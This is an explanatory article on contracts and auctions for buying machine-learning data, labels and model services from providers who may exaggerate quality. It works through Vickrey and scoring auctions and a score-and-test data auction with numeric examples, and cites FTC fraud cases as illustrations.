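# Buying machine-learning data from providers who may misstate its quality

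## Why a provider's word about its own quality is not enough

Organisations that build or use machine learning often buy part of what they need from outsiders: training data, labels, finished models, or access to a model hosted elsewhere. The buyer, who also designs the contract, usually has to choose a provider before seeing how good the product is. The provider knows more about its own cost and quality than the buyer does, a gap that economists call an information asymmetry. The provider also has a reason to exaggerate in its quality report, which is whatever it says about its own quality before or during the sale, because a better report brings more orders and higher prices. Mechanism design is the branch of economics concerned with finding rules that work well even though the people under them hold private information. Researchers now apply it to the purchase of data and models, looking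 for contracts under which a provider gains nothing from a false report.

### What the buyer pays for

A dataset is good when it helps the buyer estimate something precisely. A drug company estimating the average blood pressure of a group of patients, for example, needs fewer readings from a clinic with careful staff than from a hurried one, because the careful clinic's readings scatter less. Quality also depends on the buyer's question. In the model in *Signaling in Data Markets via Free Samples* (Ananthakrishnan, Fallah and Jordan, 2026), a provider can have precise data for one buyer's question and poor data for another's, and only the provider knows which a given buyer would get.

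Labels are judgements that people attach to data, such as "this picture shows a cat". Hu, Wainwright and Bates (2026), in *Buying Data of Unknown Quality*, consider a buyer who wants to know how often an image classifier agrees with human judgement. This buyer benefits from having more independent human labels per image, but counting the labels does not show whether they are independent. A provider might use one person's answer several times, or hire raters who all make the same mistakes, and still deliver the same number of labels.

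*Machine Learning Model Trading with Verification under Information Asymmetry* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) defines a trained model's quality, q, as the share of outcomes that meet the buyer's criteria. A model that inspects bridges for damage and classifies nine cases in ten correctly has q = 0.9, but a case it gets wrong may be a dangerous one.

In a model service, the model stays on the provider's machines, and the buyer sends it queries and pays by use. Here q depends on which model answers the queries. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that services sold by three resellers as Google's Gemini-2.5-flash were about 37 percent accurate on a medical benchmark, compared with 83.82 percent for the official service. The gap alone does not show why the resellers' services did worse.

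### Noise per sample

Datasets allow a more exact measure. Suppose the buyer wants to estimate a mean, and each sample equals that mean plus a random error with variance v. The errors are independent and average out to zero. Adding up n samples gives a total error with variance nv, and dividing the sum by n to get the average divides the variance by n². The mean squared error of the estimate is therefore

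nv / n² = v/n.

The noise per sample is v, and lower is better. A buyer gets an error of 0.1 from either 100 samples with v = 10 (10/100) or 150 samples with v = 15 (15/150). If the price per sample is the same, the noisier data costs 50% more for the same error.

Hu and colleagues use v more broadly, as the inverse of Fisher information, the standard measure of how much one observation reveals about an unknown quantity. The formula v/n then covers many estimation problems besides estimating means. In some harder problems, the error shrinks more slowly, as v/n raised to a power below one.

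To identify the better provider, a buyer needs to know both the cost of each provider's samples and their noise. To reach an error of e, a provider with noise v must supply v/e samples, which cost cv/e in total if each sample costs c. A provider with expensive samples can therefore still be the cheaper one if its noise is low enough. This is why a buyer who ranks bids by a single score may use price times noise. But only the provider knows c and v.

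### Hidden facts and hidden actions

Some of what a provider hides is fixed before the buyer arrives. A clinic, for example, already has its equipment and can't change how noisy its past readings are. Hu and colleagues study this situation, in which cost and quality are fixed and the buyer must find the right provider rather than make one improve.

Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98 percent accurate. In April 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that independent testing had found 53 percent accuracy on general-purpose text, barely better than chance. According to the FTC, the tool's model could classify only academic writing effectively, so the claim failed on the kinds of text that many customers had. CyberScoop, citing the complaint, reported that Workado had not built or trained the model, which came from the public repository Hugging Face. Workado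 settled, so the 53 percent figure remains an allegation. In August 2025, the FTC approved a final order that bars the company from advertising the accuracy of such products without competent and reliable evidence.

Asking the seller more questions does not necessarily help. From 2023, Cox Media Group (CMG) sold small businesses a service named "Active Listening", which was supposed to find nearby customers by applying AI to conversations that their phones and televisions had picked up. *In the Matter of CMG Media Corporation*, the FTC's complaint of August 26, 2026, alleges that the service used no voice data and that CMG instead resold email lists from data brokers at a significant markup. Only a fraction of the people on the lists allegedly lived near the business that was paying. When businesses were sceptical, CMG's employees had answers ready, including a claim of 570 different data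 sources. An email list does not show how it was compiled, so sceptical businesses got more claims but no evidence. CMG and two smaller firms settled for $930,000, which the FTC set aside to compensate CMG's customers. The FTC (2026) made the orders final a day after the complaint.

The provider decides other things after the sale, such as how carefully the raters read each answer or which model the service runs on a given night. Economists call such a choice a hidden action, and they call the problem it creates moral hazard. Li and colleagues build their market around a hidden action. The provider publishes several models, each with a price and an announced quality. After the buyer orders one, the provider decides which model to deliver, and it may be worse than the one ordered.

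Labelling work gives the provider's workers a similar choice. Mercor, a company that hires people to rate the output of AI models, forbids them to use language models for the work and removes those it catches. Two contractors on OpenAI projects told the journalist Joseph Cox that people had lost their jobs over this (Cox, 2026, *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*). Reviewers look for repetitive words and for work that comes back very fast. The project's written rules forbid them to use AI-detection software, on the ground that it is unreliable. A contractor who had worked for several AI companies admitted to rating at random or deliberately picking the worst answer. These anonymous accounts cannot establish how common the practice is, but they show that the provider may be in the buyer's position itself, because Mercor sells its raters' judgement but cannot observe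 how they reach it.

The two problems call for different remedies. If the buyer worries about fixed facts, it needs a way to get providers to reveal them so that it can pick the best provider. If it worries about actions, picking the best provider is not enough, because that provider can still skimp on the work. Many purchases involve both problems.

### Why a flat price attracts poor data

A buyer who ignores the quality reports and offers every provider the same price per sample runs into a problem that the economist George Akerlof explained in 1970. His example was the market for used cars, but his argument applies equally to data.

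Suppose half the providers in a market sell precise samples, with v = 10, which cost them 8 each, and the other half sell noisy samples, with v = 20, which cost them 3 each. By the formula v/n, one precise sample is as informative as two noisy ones, so a buyer who values a precise sample at 10 values a noisy one at 5. If buyers could see quality, both kinds could trade, with a gain of 2 on every sample. If they can't, they will offer at most the average value, 7.5. Providers of precise data would lose 0.5 on each sample at that price, so they leave. Buyers then realise that only noisy data remains and offer no more than 5, so precise data is no longer traded, even though both sides would have gained from trading it.

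This depends on the mix of providers. If at least 60 percent sell precise data, the average value reaches 8 and the providers of precise data can afford to stay. But at a price of 8 they earn nothing, while providers of noisy data earn 5 on every sample. Anyone who can choose which kind to produce will therefore choose the noisy kind, so the buyer now has a problem with hidden actions as well as hidden facts.

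Advertising does not solve this problem. A provider with v = 20 can write "v = 10" on its website for free, so the buyer has no reason to believe anyone who writes it. Li and colleagues describe the same retreat in markets for models, where wary buyers may order only the lowest-quality version or stop buying. Christopher Mufarrige, who heads consumer protection at the FTC, made a related point about the Workado case, saying that misleading claims make it harder for legitimate providers to reach customers.

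### When honesty is the best policy

To see what would make truthful reporting in a provider's own interest, consider two providers, A and B, and a buyer who wants an error of 0.1. A provider with noise v must deliver 10v samples, and each sample costs the provider 4. A has v = 10, so it needs 100 samples and would spend 400. B has v = 15, so it needs 150 samples and would spend 600.

Suppose for now that the buyer knows both noise levels but not the costs. Each provider names a price for the whole job, in whole dollars, and the lower price wins. If the buyer pays the winner's price, A will ask for more than 400, since it would earn nothing at that price. If it expects B to ask for 600, it asks for 599. Neither provider can then do better by changing only its own price, because B could win only at a loss, and A would either earn less or risk losing the order. A set of strategies with this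 property is called an equilibrium. This equilibrium is a fragile basis for a contract because A has to guess B's price. If B had asked for 500, A's best price would have been 499.

Now suppose the buyer pays the winner the price the loser asked for. A's own price then affects only whether A wins, not how much it receives. If A asks for its true cost of 400, it wins exactly when the job would pay more than 400. Asking for its true cost is therefore a dominant strategy, an action that is best whatever the others do. A contract is incentive-compatible if no provider gains by misreporting, and this one is incentive-compatible for costs. It is also individually rational, which means that honest providers do not lose by taking part. A makes a profit of 200, and B receives nothing but also spends nothing.

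In symbols, let U(r | c) be the expected profit of a provider whose true cost is c and who reports r. The two requirements are

- incentive compatibility: U(c | c) ≥ U(r | c) for every true cost c and every report r;
- individual rationality: U(c | c) ≥ 0 for every true cost c.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues impose both requirements in a weaker form. In their auction, honesty must give a provider its best result on average over its rivals' possible costs, assuming the rivals are honest too. A dominant strategy is best whatever the rivals do. Hu and colleagues prove that reporting costs honestly is a dominant strategy in an auction of the second type, even when the buyer also decides how much data to order, as long as the buyer knows how noisy each provider's data is.

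The contract fails if the buyer lacks that knowledge and has to rely on the providers' own quality reports. Suppose B claims v = 5 instead of 15. B now appears to need only 50 samples, so it asks a price of 200 and beats A. The buyer pays A's price of 400. B spends 200 on 50 samples and keeps the other 200, whereas it would have earned nothing by reporting honestly. The buyer's error is 15/50 = 0.3, three times what it ordered. Hu and colleagues find that in their auction, too, understating the noise improves a provider's chance of winning and lets the winner deliver less for the same total payment.

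A perfect check would fix this. If the buyer could learn the true noise after delivery, and paid nothing whenever it exceeded the claim, B would lose the 200 it spent on its samples. Overstating noise would not help a provider either. If A claimed v = 12, it would have to deliver 120 samples for the same 600 and would earn 120 instead of 200. Hu and colleagues prove that under a perfect check, honestly reporting both cost and noise is a dominant strategy.

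Real checks make mistakes, which can violate individual rationality by making an honest provider expect a loss. If a check wrongly fails A's honest delivery half the time, A expects to receive 300 but has to spend 400. A therefore declines to take part, and the buyer loses the better provider.

### The order of events

A purchase runs through five steps, and each of the main answers to the problem acts at a particular point among them.

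| Step | What happens | Answers that act here |
|---|---|---|
| Report | Providers state a price and a quality | Free samples, which give the buyer some evidence beside the claim |
| Selection | The buyer turns the bids into a choice of provider | Scoring the bids on price and quality |
| Delivery | The winner hands over the data or model, or runs the service | None directly; hidden actions happen here |
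| Check | The buyer compares the delivery with the report | Testing the delivery; comparing providers with one another when there is no answer key |
| Payment | The buyer pays in full, in part or not at all | Paying for measured results |

A provider's incentive to cheat depends on when it bears its costs. In the auction of Hu and colleagues, the bids determine the payment at selection, but the buyer pays only after the test, and a provider that fails has already spent money collecting the data. Li and colleagues also put the check before the payment, but in their market a rejected model costs the provider nothing, because the cost they count is compensation to the people whose data went into the model, which is due only once the buyer accepts. A provider that cheats in that market therefore risks only a lost sale.

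In the market of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, providers commit to a number of free samples before they know which buyer will come and how good their data will be for that buyer's question, so samples meant as advertising can reveal poor data. The model also assumes that the free samples come from the same source as the data for sale and that providers don't pick the best ones. A provider could defeat the scheme by taking more care with the samples than with the data it sells. Scoring doesn't prevent this either, since the buyer ranks the bids before anyone has delivered anything. To influence effort, or the choice of model behind a service, the buyer has to make the payment depend on something it can observe after delivery.

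## Scoring bids on price and quality

A buyer can set a minimum standard, say noise no higher than v = 12, and take the lowest price among the providers who meet it. This is easy to run, but it can pick the wrong provider. A provider with v = 12 and a price of 0.18 per sample beats one with v = 6 and a price of 0.19, although the buyer would need only half as many samples from the second to reach the same error. A provider with v = 13 can't win, however low its price. Alternatively, the buyer can have providers bid on both quality and price, and announce beforehand how it will trade one against the other.

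### The second-price rule

In *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* (1961), the economist William Vickrey proposed paying the winner of a sealed-bid auction the price that the best loser asked for. He wrote mainly about selling, where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, but the same logic applies to a buyer who takes the lowest price.

When the winner receives its asking price, the wrong bidder can win if the bidders misjudge each other. Under Vickrey's rule, bidders only have to work out their own costs, which Vickrey expected would save them trouble and attract more of them. The buyer pays the same price on average under both methods when the bidders resemble each other and all bid as well as they can.

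Vickrey also saw ways to abuse the rule. A buyer could invent a losing bid just above the winner's and pay barely more than the winner asked. He therefore wanted a trustworthy outsider to collect and certify the bids, and the winner to see the bid that set the price. A winner could also work with a corrupt purchasing agent to bribe the runner-up, so that the third bid sets the price. Honest bidding is best only if the bidders do not collude.

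### Making quality a term of the bid

*Design Competition through Multidimensional Auctions* (Che, 1993) studies government purchases in which firms bid both a price and a quality. The buyer announces a scoring rule, a formula that turns each bid into a single score, and the best score wins. In a first-score auction, the winner delivers the quality it bid at the price it bid. In a second-score auction, the winner only has to match the score of the best losing bid, so it can charge more than it bid.

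Che found that the buyer does better with a scoring rule that gives quality less weight than the buyer's own valuation does. That valuation is what the quality is worth to the buyer minus the price.

Suppose a unit of quality is worth 100 to the buyer. Provider 1 can supply quality q at a cost of 50q², and provider 2 at a cost of 100q². The buyer scores each bid as 100q − p, where p is the price. Provider 1 does best with q = 1, which costs 50 and leaves a surplus of 50. Provider 2 does best with q = 0.5, which costs 25 and leaves a surplus of 25. Provider 1 wins and has to match provider 2's best score of 25, so it charges 75 and earns 25. The buyer also gains 25.

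Now the buyer announces a score of 80q − p. Provider 1 lowers its quality to 0.8, at a cost of 32. Provider 2's best offer is q = 0.4 at its cost of 16, which scores 16. Provider 1 wins again by matching that score with a price of 48. The buyer receives quality that is really worth 80, so it gains 32 instead of 25. The lower quality reduces the total gain from its maximum of 50 to 48. But provider 1's profit, which equals its lead over its rival, falls from 25 to 16, and the buyer gets most of the difference.

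For this to work, the buyer has to stick to the announced formula, even if another bid looks better once the bids are open. *Properties of scoring auctions* (Asker and Cantillon, 2008) notes that procurement rules usually hold a public buyer to its formula, whereas a private buyer might need a contract and an independent audit. *The design of multidimensional auctions* (Branco, 1997) finds a limit to Che's result: if the firms' costs are correlated in a certain way, the buyer needs a second stage, in which it bargains with the chosen firm over quality.

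Asker and Cantillon found that the buyer always does better with scoring than with minimum quality standards and a contest on price. They also found that scoring does better than a "beauty contest", in which the buyer says that quality matters without saying how much and each supplier makes one offer, if suppliers submit sealed bids under a second-price rule. Suppliers who have to guess the buyer's taste sometimes offer the wrong combination of price and quality. In a "menu auction", each supplier submits a list of combinations and the buyer picks one. Under the same second-price rule, this does as well as scoring, but suppliers have to prepare many more offers. Some buyers prefer a menu auction to scoring when winners receive the price they bid.

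By 2003, highway agencies in 38 US states used a form of scoring called A+B bidding on large projects. They scored each bid on its price and the number of days the work would take, weighting the days by what a day of roadworks costs drivers. European Union directives of 2004 required public buyers who weigh quality against price to publish the weights in advance.

*Test-Time Compute Games* (Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) proposes a second-score auction for language-model services. A model usually answers better if it uses more computation per query, and the buyer pays for that computation even when the improvement is not worth the price. In the paper's example, a provider can reach 70 percent accuracy at a cost of $0.25 or 90 percent at a cost of $1, and the buyer values each percentage point at 2 cents. The extra 20 points are worth $0.40 to the buyer but cost $0.75.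 A provider that charges its cost plus 25 percent earns about 25 cents from the more accurate option and 6 cents from the other, so it prefers the first. The buyer accepts because the only rival is even worse.

In the auction, each provider bids a quality and a price. The provider with the highest score, which is value minus price, wins and is paid the value of its own quality minus the best losing score. Each provider's dominant strategy is to choose the mode with the largest gap between value and cost, and to bid that cost. The provider in the example switches to the cheap mode. Its rival's best offer would leave the buyer with $0.50, so the provider is paid $1.40 − $0.50 = $0.90. The total gain per query rises from $0.80 to $1.15, but the buyer gets $0.50, slightly less than the $0.55 it had before. Because the provider has only one weak rival, it takes more than the whole increase. In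 experiments with open models on standard benchmarks, Artola Velasco and colleagues found that the present way of charging was up to 19 percent inefficient.

A highway agency can count the days a contractor takes. Artola Velasco and colleagues likewise assume that the platform running the auction can verify the quality of the answers.

### A score for data

A data buyer has to decide whom to buy from and how many samples to order. Hu and colleagues combine the two decisions in one auction. Suppose for now that the buyer knows each provider's noise, v, perhaps because it has tested the providers on a public task or a regulator certifies them. Only the cost per sample, c, is private.

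The buyer dislikes both error and expense. Let β be the weight it puts on accuracy, in money per unit of mean squared error. If it buys n samples with noise v at a price of p each, its loss is

L(n) = βv/n + pn.

The first term is the cost of the remaining error and falls as n grows. The second is the bill, which rises. The loss is lowest where the derivative is zero:

−βv/n² + p = 0, so n = √(βv/p).

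This is a minimum because the second derivative, 2βv/n³, is positive. At this quantity both terms equal √(βpv), which means that the buyer spends exactly as much on data as the remaining error costs it. The total loss is

L = 2√(βpv).

This formula depends on price and noise only through their product, the score s = p·v, which is the price of one unit of information. The buyer therefore does best with the provider whose score is lowest, whatever the value of β. In this model the buyer gains nothing by splitting the order, so one provider supplies everything.

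The auction runs as follows. Each provider bids a price p, the buyer computes s = p·v, and the lowest score wins. Let s₂ be the best losing score. The winner receives a price per sample of

s₂/v,

which makes a unit of its information cost as much as the runner-up asked. The buyer puts this price into the quantity formula and orders

n = √(βv/(s₂/v)) = √β·v/√s₂.

The total payment is s₂/v × n = √(β·s₂), and the buyer's loss is 2√(β·s₂). If only one provider bids, the buyer replaces s₂ with a ceiling it set in advance.

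Hu and colleagues also extend the auction to problems in which the error shrinks more slowly than v/n. The score and the price per sample stay the same, and only the quantity formula changes.

Here are three providers bidding for an order from a buyer with β = 1000, so reducing the mean squared error by 0.01 is worth 10 to the buyer.

| Provider | Cost per sample (c) | Noise (v) | Score if honest (c × v) |
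|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.12 | 10 | 1.20 |
| B | 0.10 | 15 | 1.50 |
| C | 0.18 | 12 | 2.16 |

If all three bid their costs, A wins because it provides the most information for the money, even though B's samples are the cheapest. B's score sets the price at 1.50/10 = 0.15 per sample. The buyer orders √1000 × 10/√1.5, or about 258 samples, and pays 38.73. The samples cost A 30.98, so it earns 7.75. The mean squared error is 10/258 = 0.039, which adds another 38.73 to the buyer's loss, for a total of 77.46.

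### Why bidding the true cost is a dominant strategy

Take any provider and fix its rivals' bids. Let s be the lowest score among the rivals. The provider wins if p·v is below s, or in other words if its price is below s/v. If it wins, it receives s/v per sample and sells √β·v/√s samples, so its profit is

(s/v − c) × √β·v/√s.

The bid p does not appear in this formula. It only decides whether the provider wins. There are two cases to check.

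- If c is below s/v, winning is profitable. Every bid below s/v earns the same profit and every bid above it earns nothing, so a bid of c is as good as any.
- If c is above s/v, winning would mean a loss. A bid of c loses the auction and earns zero, and no other bid does better.

If c equals s/v, the provider earns zero either way. Bidding c is therefore a dominant strategy, and since it never leads to a loss, the auction is also individually rational.

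In the example, A could raise its bid from 0.12 to 0.14 and still win at the same price of 0.15. If it bid 0.16, its score would be 1.60, and it would lose the order to B and forgo a profit of 7.75. B could win by bidding 0.07, which would lower its score to 1.05. But A's score of 1.20 would then set B's price at 1.20/15 = 0.08 per sample, and B would lose 0.02 on each of 433 samples, or 8.66 in all.

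Not knowing the costs still increases the buyer's loss. If the buyer knew that A's samples cost 0.12 and could pay exactly that, its loss would be 2√(1000 × 1.2) = 69.28, which is 8.18 less than under the auction. A's profit accounts for 7.75 of this difference. The other 0.43 is waste, because the buyer orders 258 samples at the higher price when 289 would be efficient. Both parts shrink as the runner-up's score gets closer to the winner's. With a fourth provider whose score was 1.25, the buyer's loss would fall to 70.71. The buyer would also be tempted to use Vickrey's invented bid, since making up a losing score of 1.21 would cut A's profit from 7.75 to 0.29.

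### When the buyer has to take the noise on trust

If the buyer doesn't know v and uses each provider's quality report instead, the price per sample, the quantity and the score all depend on that report.

B has v = 15 but claims v = 10. This lowers its score to 0.10 × 10 = 1.00, so it beats A, and A's 1.20 becomes the best losing score. B receives 0.12 per sample and sells about 289 samples for 34.64. The samples cost B 28.87, so it makes a profit of 5.77. It would have earned nothing by reporting honestly. Using the formula with B's claimed v, the buyer expects a loss of 69.28. The true error is 15/289 = 0.052, which makes the actual loss 86.60, compared with 77.46 if both providers had reported honestly.

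The best provider, A, has the same temptation. It would win if it were honest, but if it claims v = 5 instead of 10, it has to deliver only 129 samples instead of 258. The best losing score is still B's 1.50, so A still receives 38.73 in total, and its profit triples to 23.24.

The general formulas show why. If a provider wins with a claimed noise of v′, its profit is

√(β·s₂) − c × √β·v′/√s₂.

The payment does not depend on the noise a provider claims, but the cost of the samples falls in proportion to that claim. A lower claim also improves the score. If nobody checks, a provider therefore does best to bid its true cost and claim the lowest noise the buyer will accept, whatever its rivals do. The buyer's loss is (1 + v/v′) × √(β·s₂), where v is the true noise and v′ is the claimed noise, so halving the claim doubles the part of the loss that comes from error.

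If the lowest acceptable claim is v = 5 and all three providers make it, the scores become 0.60 for A, 0.50 for B and 0.90 for C. The claimed noise figures are now identical, so only price affects the ranking. The provider with the cheapest samples wins, and having good data is no advantage.

| Reports | Winner | Samples | Payment | Winner's profit | Mean squared error | Buyer's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
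| All honest | A | 258 | 38.73 | 7.75 | 0.039 | 77.46 |
| Only B lies, claiming v = 10 | B | 289 | 34.64 | 5.77 | 0.052 | 86.60 |
| Only A lies, claiming v = 5 | A | 129 | 38.73 | 23.24 | 0.077 | 116.19 |
| All three claim v = 5 | B | 204 | 24.49 | 4.08 | 0.073 | 97.98 |

The buyer pays least when everyone lies, so it can't tell from the bill that anything has gone wrong.

Hu and colleagues saw the same incentive in a simulation based on CIFAR-10H, a set of images with many human labels each. Ten simulated providers sold labels, and the number of independent labels they actually supplied per image ranged from 2 to 10. When the others reported honestly and nobody checked, a provider did best by claiming the largest number it could.

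The score thus leads providers to report their prices honestly but rewards them for exaggerating their quality. This isn't a problem for a buyer that can measure quality before the sale, but a buyer that can't may do worse than if it had ignored the quality reports and picked a provider some other way.

### Why two private facts are harder to elicit than one

When the buyer knows v, a provider can lie only about its cost. That lie changes its score, which only determines whether it wins, so the second-score payment removes the gain from lying. But a provider that reports both cost and v can change them together and keep its score the same, and the second-score payment doesn't prevent it from gaining this way. For example, A can double its price to 0.24 and halve its claimed noise to 5, which leaves its score at 1.20, the same as if it were honest. Its chance of winning and its total payment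 don't change, but it delivers half as many samples.

Economists encountered a more general form of this difficulty well before anyone used auctions to buy machine-learning data. Armstrong (1996) pointed out that work on mechanism design typically assumed that all private information fits into a single number. If that number is a provider's cost, the buyer can rank providers from lowest cost to highest. Each provider is mainly tempted to overstate its cost slightly, so the buyer can go through the ranking and give each one just enough profit to make it report its true cost.

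Asker and Cantillon (2010), in *Procurement when price and quality matter*, consider suppliers who differ both in their fixed cost and in how much it costs them to raise quality. Whether a supplier with a low fixed cost and expensive quality is better than one with the opposite combination, and which of them will want to imitate the other, depends on the details of the market. The best contract for the buyer changes even with the number of suppliers, and no simple auction achieves it.

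Rochet and Choné (1998), in *Ironing, Sweeping, and Multidimensional Screening*, studied the reverse problem, in which a monopolist sells to customers who differ in several tastes. They found that the most profitable contract usually gives some different customers the same terms, which economists call bunching. They also note that a seller who can vary only one term, such as quantity, cannot separate customers who differ in several ways. Armstrong found that the seller will turn away some low-value customers. A data buyer who faced the same difficulty might have to offer the same terms to quite different providers, or terms that some useful providers would refuse.

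Scoring still does fairly well in some of these settings. Asker and Cantillon (2008) show that it can reduce a supplier's many private facts about cost to one, the largest surplus the supplier can offer under the announced formula. Suppliers then bid as they would in an ordinary auction. This works if the facts are independent across suppliers and the score has the form "value of quality minus price", which price times noise does not have. *Procurement Auctions with General Price-Quality Evaluation* (Hanazono, Nakabayashi and Tsuruoka, 2013) gives a framework for a much broader class of scores. Zheng (2000) found that in some auctions with several private facts, the seller's best design is almost a Vickrey auction, with a minimum price and a well-chosen score to rank the bids.

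Asker and Cantillon (2010) used simulations to compare ways of buying on price and quality. On average, the best scoring auction captured more than two thirds of what a buyer could gain by using the best possible contract instead of an efficient auction. Bargaining with one supplier after another often left the buyer worse off than the efficient auction. But in their model, the buyer can write quality into the contract and enforce it. A supplier that promises high quality therefore has to pay to produce it, and this costs more for a supplier that is bad at producing it.

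In the auction of Hu and colleagues, promising low noise costs a provider nothing extra. Suppose two providers each spend 0.10 per sample, but one has noise v = 10 and the other v = 20. If the buyer pays either of them P for n samples, the profit is P − 0.10n. This profit doesn't depend on noise, so both providers rank every combination of payment and quantity the same way. Whatever formula, weights or menu the buyer announces, the noisy provider can earn as much as the precise one by making the same report. To give them different incentives, the buyer has to make the payment depend on the delivered data, for example by testing it.

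## Testing the delivery and withholding payment if it falls short

In Hu and colleagues' scheme, the buyer uses the delivered samples to estimate how noisy they are, and pays nothing if the estimate is worse than the provider claimed. A provider can still win the order by exaggerating, but it then has to spend money on data it probably won't be paid for.

### How the contract works

1. The auction runs as it does for known quality, but with the noise that each provider claims, v′, in place of its true noise, v. The winner has to deliver √β·v′/√s₂ samples for a total payment of √(β·s₂), where β is the buyer's weight on accuracy and s₂ is the best losing score.
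2. The winner collects the samples and delivers them.
3. The buyer computes an estimate of the noise, v̂. If v̂ is no higher than v′, it pays in full. Otherwise it pays nothing, and the provider bears the cost of the samples.

In the main analysis, the buyer keeps the samples but pays nothing if they fail the test, so it has a reason to report a failure. Hu and colleagues assume that it still runs the test honestly. A cautious provider would want the contract to include the formula and an outsider to apply it, for much the same reason that Vickrey wanted an outsider to certify the bids.

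### Why honesty is dominant when the test is exact

Suppose that the test reveals the true noise, so v̂ = v. A provider that wins with a claim of v′ then earns

- √(β/s₂) × (s₂ − c·v′) if v′ is at least v, because it passes;
- −√(β/s₂) × c·v′ if v′ is below v, because it fails and still pays for the samples.

The factor √(β/s₂) is positive and depends only on the buyer and the rivals. The proof compares an honest report (p = c and v′ = v) with everything else the provider could do.

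A provider that understates its noise loses money if it wins and earns nothing if it doesn't. If it wins with a claim of v or more, its profit falls as the claim rises, because it has to deliver more samples for the same total payment. The most it can earn by winning is therefore √(β/s₂) × (s₂ − c·v), which it gets by claiming exactly v. This is positive when c·v, the provider's score when it is honest, is below s₂. An honest provider therefore wins exactly when winning is profitable, and no other report can earn it more, whatever its rivals bid.

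In the example with β = 1000, B would now lose 28.87, the cost of its 289 samples, if it claimed v = 10, and A would lose 15.49 if it claimed v = 5. If A claimed v = 12 instead, its profit would fall from 7.75 to 1.55. Halving the claimed noise and doubling the price also no longer works, because a provider whose claim fails is not paid, whatever the price.

### What a noisy test does to honest providers

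A real buyer has only a few hundred samples from which to estimate the noise, so the test sometimes gives the wrong answer. Let π be the probability that a provider passes with a given report. If it wins, its expected profit is

√(β/s₂) × (π·s₂ − c·v′),

which is positive only if π is greater than c·v′/s₂.

This threshold is 1.20/1.50 = 0.80 for A when it reports honestly against B's score of 1.50, and 1.00/1.20 = 0.83 for B when it claims v = 10 against A's score of 1.20. A must therefore pass the test more than 80 percent of the time when it is honest, and B must fail more than 17 percent of the time when it lies. A's own lie needs more attention, because A breaks even on a claim of v = 5 if it passes only 40 percent of the time. Honesty is still better for A if the lie lowers its chance of passing by more than 0.40.

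*Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (Shi, Bates and Wainwright, 2024) models a similar decision by a drug company, which pays for a clinical trial only if the reward it expects from approval justifies the cost and risk.

The obvious test compares the claim with the sample variance, which is the average squared distance of the samples from their mean. An honest provider fails this test about half the time, because the sample variance exceeds the true variance about that often. A would then expect to receive 19.36 and spend 30.98, so it stays out if honesty is its only option. Without A, an honest B would compete against C's score of 2.16 and would need to pass 69 percent of the time, so it stays out too. Only C, the worst of the three, is left. It faces no competition and will take part if the buyer's price ceiling is high enough.

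A can also claim more noise than it really has. If its errors follow a normal distribution and B's score stays at 1.50, A's best claim is about v = 11.6. It then passes the test about 97 percent of the time and expects to earn about 1.8. The buyer gets more data than it would from an honest A for the same payment, so a strict test can benefit the buyer as long as A stays. But if a fourth provider had a score of 1.25, A could not make a profit with any claim.

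### A more lenient test

Hu and colleagues recommend a test that rejects a claim only when the data clearly contradict it. Instead of the sample variance, S², the buyer uses a lower confidence bound, which is the sample variance minus a safety margin:

v̂ = S² − z × √((m₄ − S⁴)/n).

Here m₄ is the average fourth power of the samples' distances from their mean, and the square root measures how far S² typically strays from the true variance. The buyer chooses z to set how often honest providers fail. With z = 1.645, they fail about 5 percent of the time in large samples. For normally distributed errors, m₄ is about three times S⁴, so the formula simplifies to

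v̂ ≈ S² × (1 − z√(2/n)).

B's lie involves 289 samples, so √(2/289) = 0.083 and the safety margin is 1.645 × 0.083, or about 14 percent. To pass with a claim of v = 10, B needs a sample variance of at most 10/0.863 = 11.6. Its true variance is 15, and the sample variance has a standard deviation of about 15 × 0.083 = 1.25. B therefore needs a sample variance 2.7 standard deviations below the true value, which happens about 0.3 percent of the time. It would spend 28.87 on samples and expect to receive about 0.10.

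| Report | Chance of passing needed to break even | Chance under the plain test | Chance under the lenient test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is honest (v = 10) | 0.80 | about 0.50 | about 0.95 |
| A claims v = 5 | 0.40 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 |
| B claims v = 10 | 0.83 | under 0.01 | about 0.003 |

A smaller lie doesn't help B either. B's samples cost 0.10 each, and 0.10 × 12 equals A's score, so B can profit against A only by claiming less than v = 12. Even a claim just under 12 would pass only about 13 percent of the time. A now expects to earn 5.81 by being honest, and its best possible claim is very close to the truth.

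The buyer could be even more lenient and let honest providers fail only 1 percent of the time. B's chance of passing would then rise to about 2 percent, still far below 0.83. The test works because 289 samples are enough to tell a variance of 15 from one of 10. If β were 10 instead of 1000, the buyer would have only 29 samples to test for the same lie, and B would pass roughly three times in four. Small orders are therefore harder to protect. Exaggeration also shrinks the order, leaving fewer samples to test, so the buyer needs to set a lowest claim that it will accept.

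*LLM eBay* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) protects honest sellers differently, by limiting how much an unlucky test result can cost them. The paper simulates a market for language models that sellers have adapted to a particular writing style. Each seller describes its model's style. The platform has the model write responses to hidden prompts, then adjusts the price according to how well they match the description.

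Capping the deduction at 12 percent of the price raised participation from 67.7 percent of sellers to 100 percent and cut the share of sellers who made a loss from 32.3 percent to zero. The average error in the descriptions was 0.015 with or without the cap, compared with 0.424 without any check. However, sellers earn more by being honest only if a false description attracts too few extra buyers to make up for the lower price. The platform also checks only style, so an accurately described model can still be bad.

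### How close to honesty the contract gets

When the test is noisy, complete honesty is no longer exactly optimal, but Hu and colleagues prove that an almost honest report is almost optimal if the order is large. They assume that all costs and noise levels lie within known limits, and that the buyer's estimate of the noise gets closer to the true level as the number of samples grows.

Let N be the smallest order that the contract can produce, which grows in proportion to √β. For every provider whose cost and noise are below the upper limits, the theorem concerns the report

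p = c/(1 − λ) and v′ = v + τ,

where τ and λ are small numbers that shrink towards zero as N grows. If N is large enough, then whatever the other providers report:

- the provider does not expect a loss from this report;
- no other report would raise its expected profit, divided by √β, by more than ε, which also shrinks towards zero.

The provider adds τ to its noise as a buffer against bad luck in the test. Hu and colleagues choose τ so that an estimate is unlikely to be wrong by that much, and λ is an upper limit on the probability of such an error.

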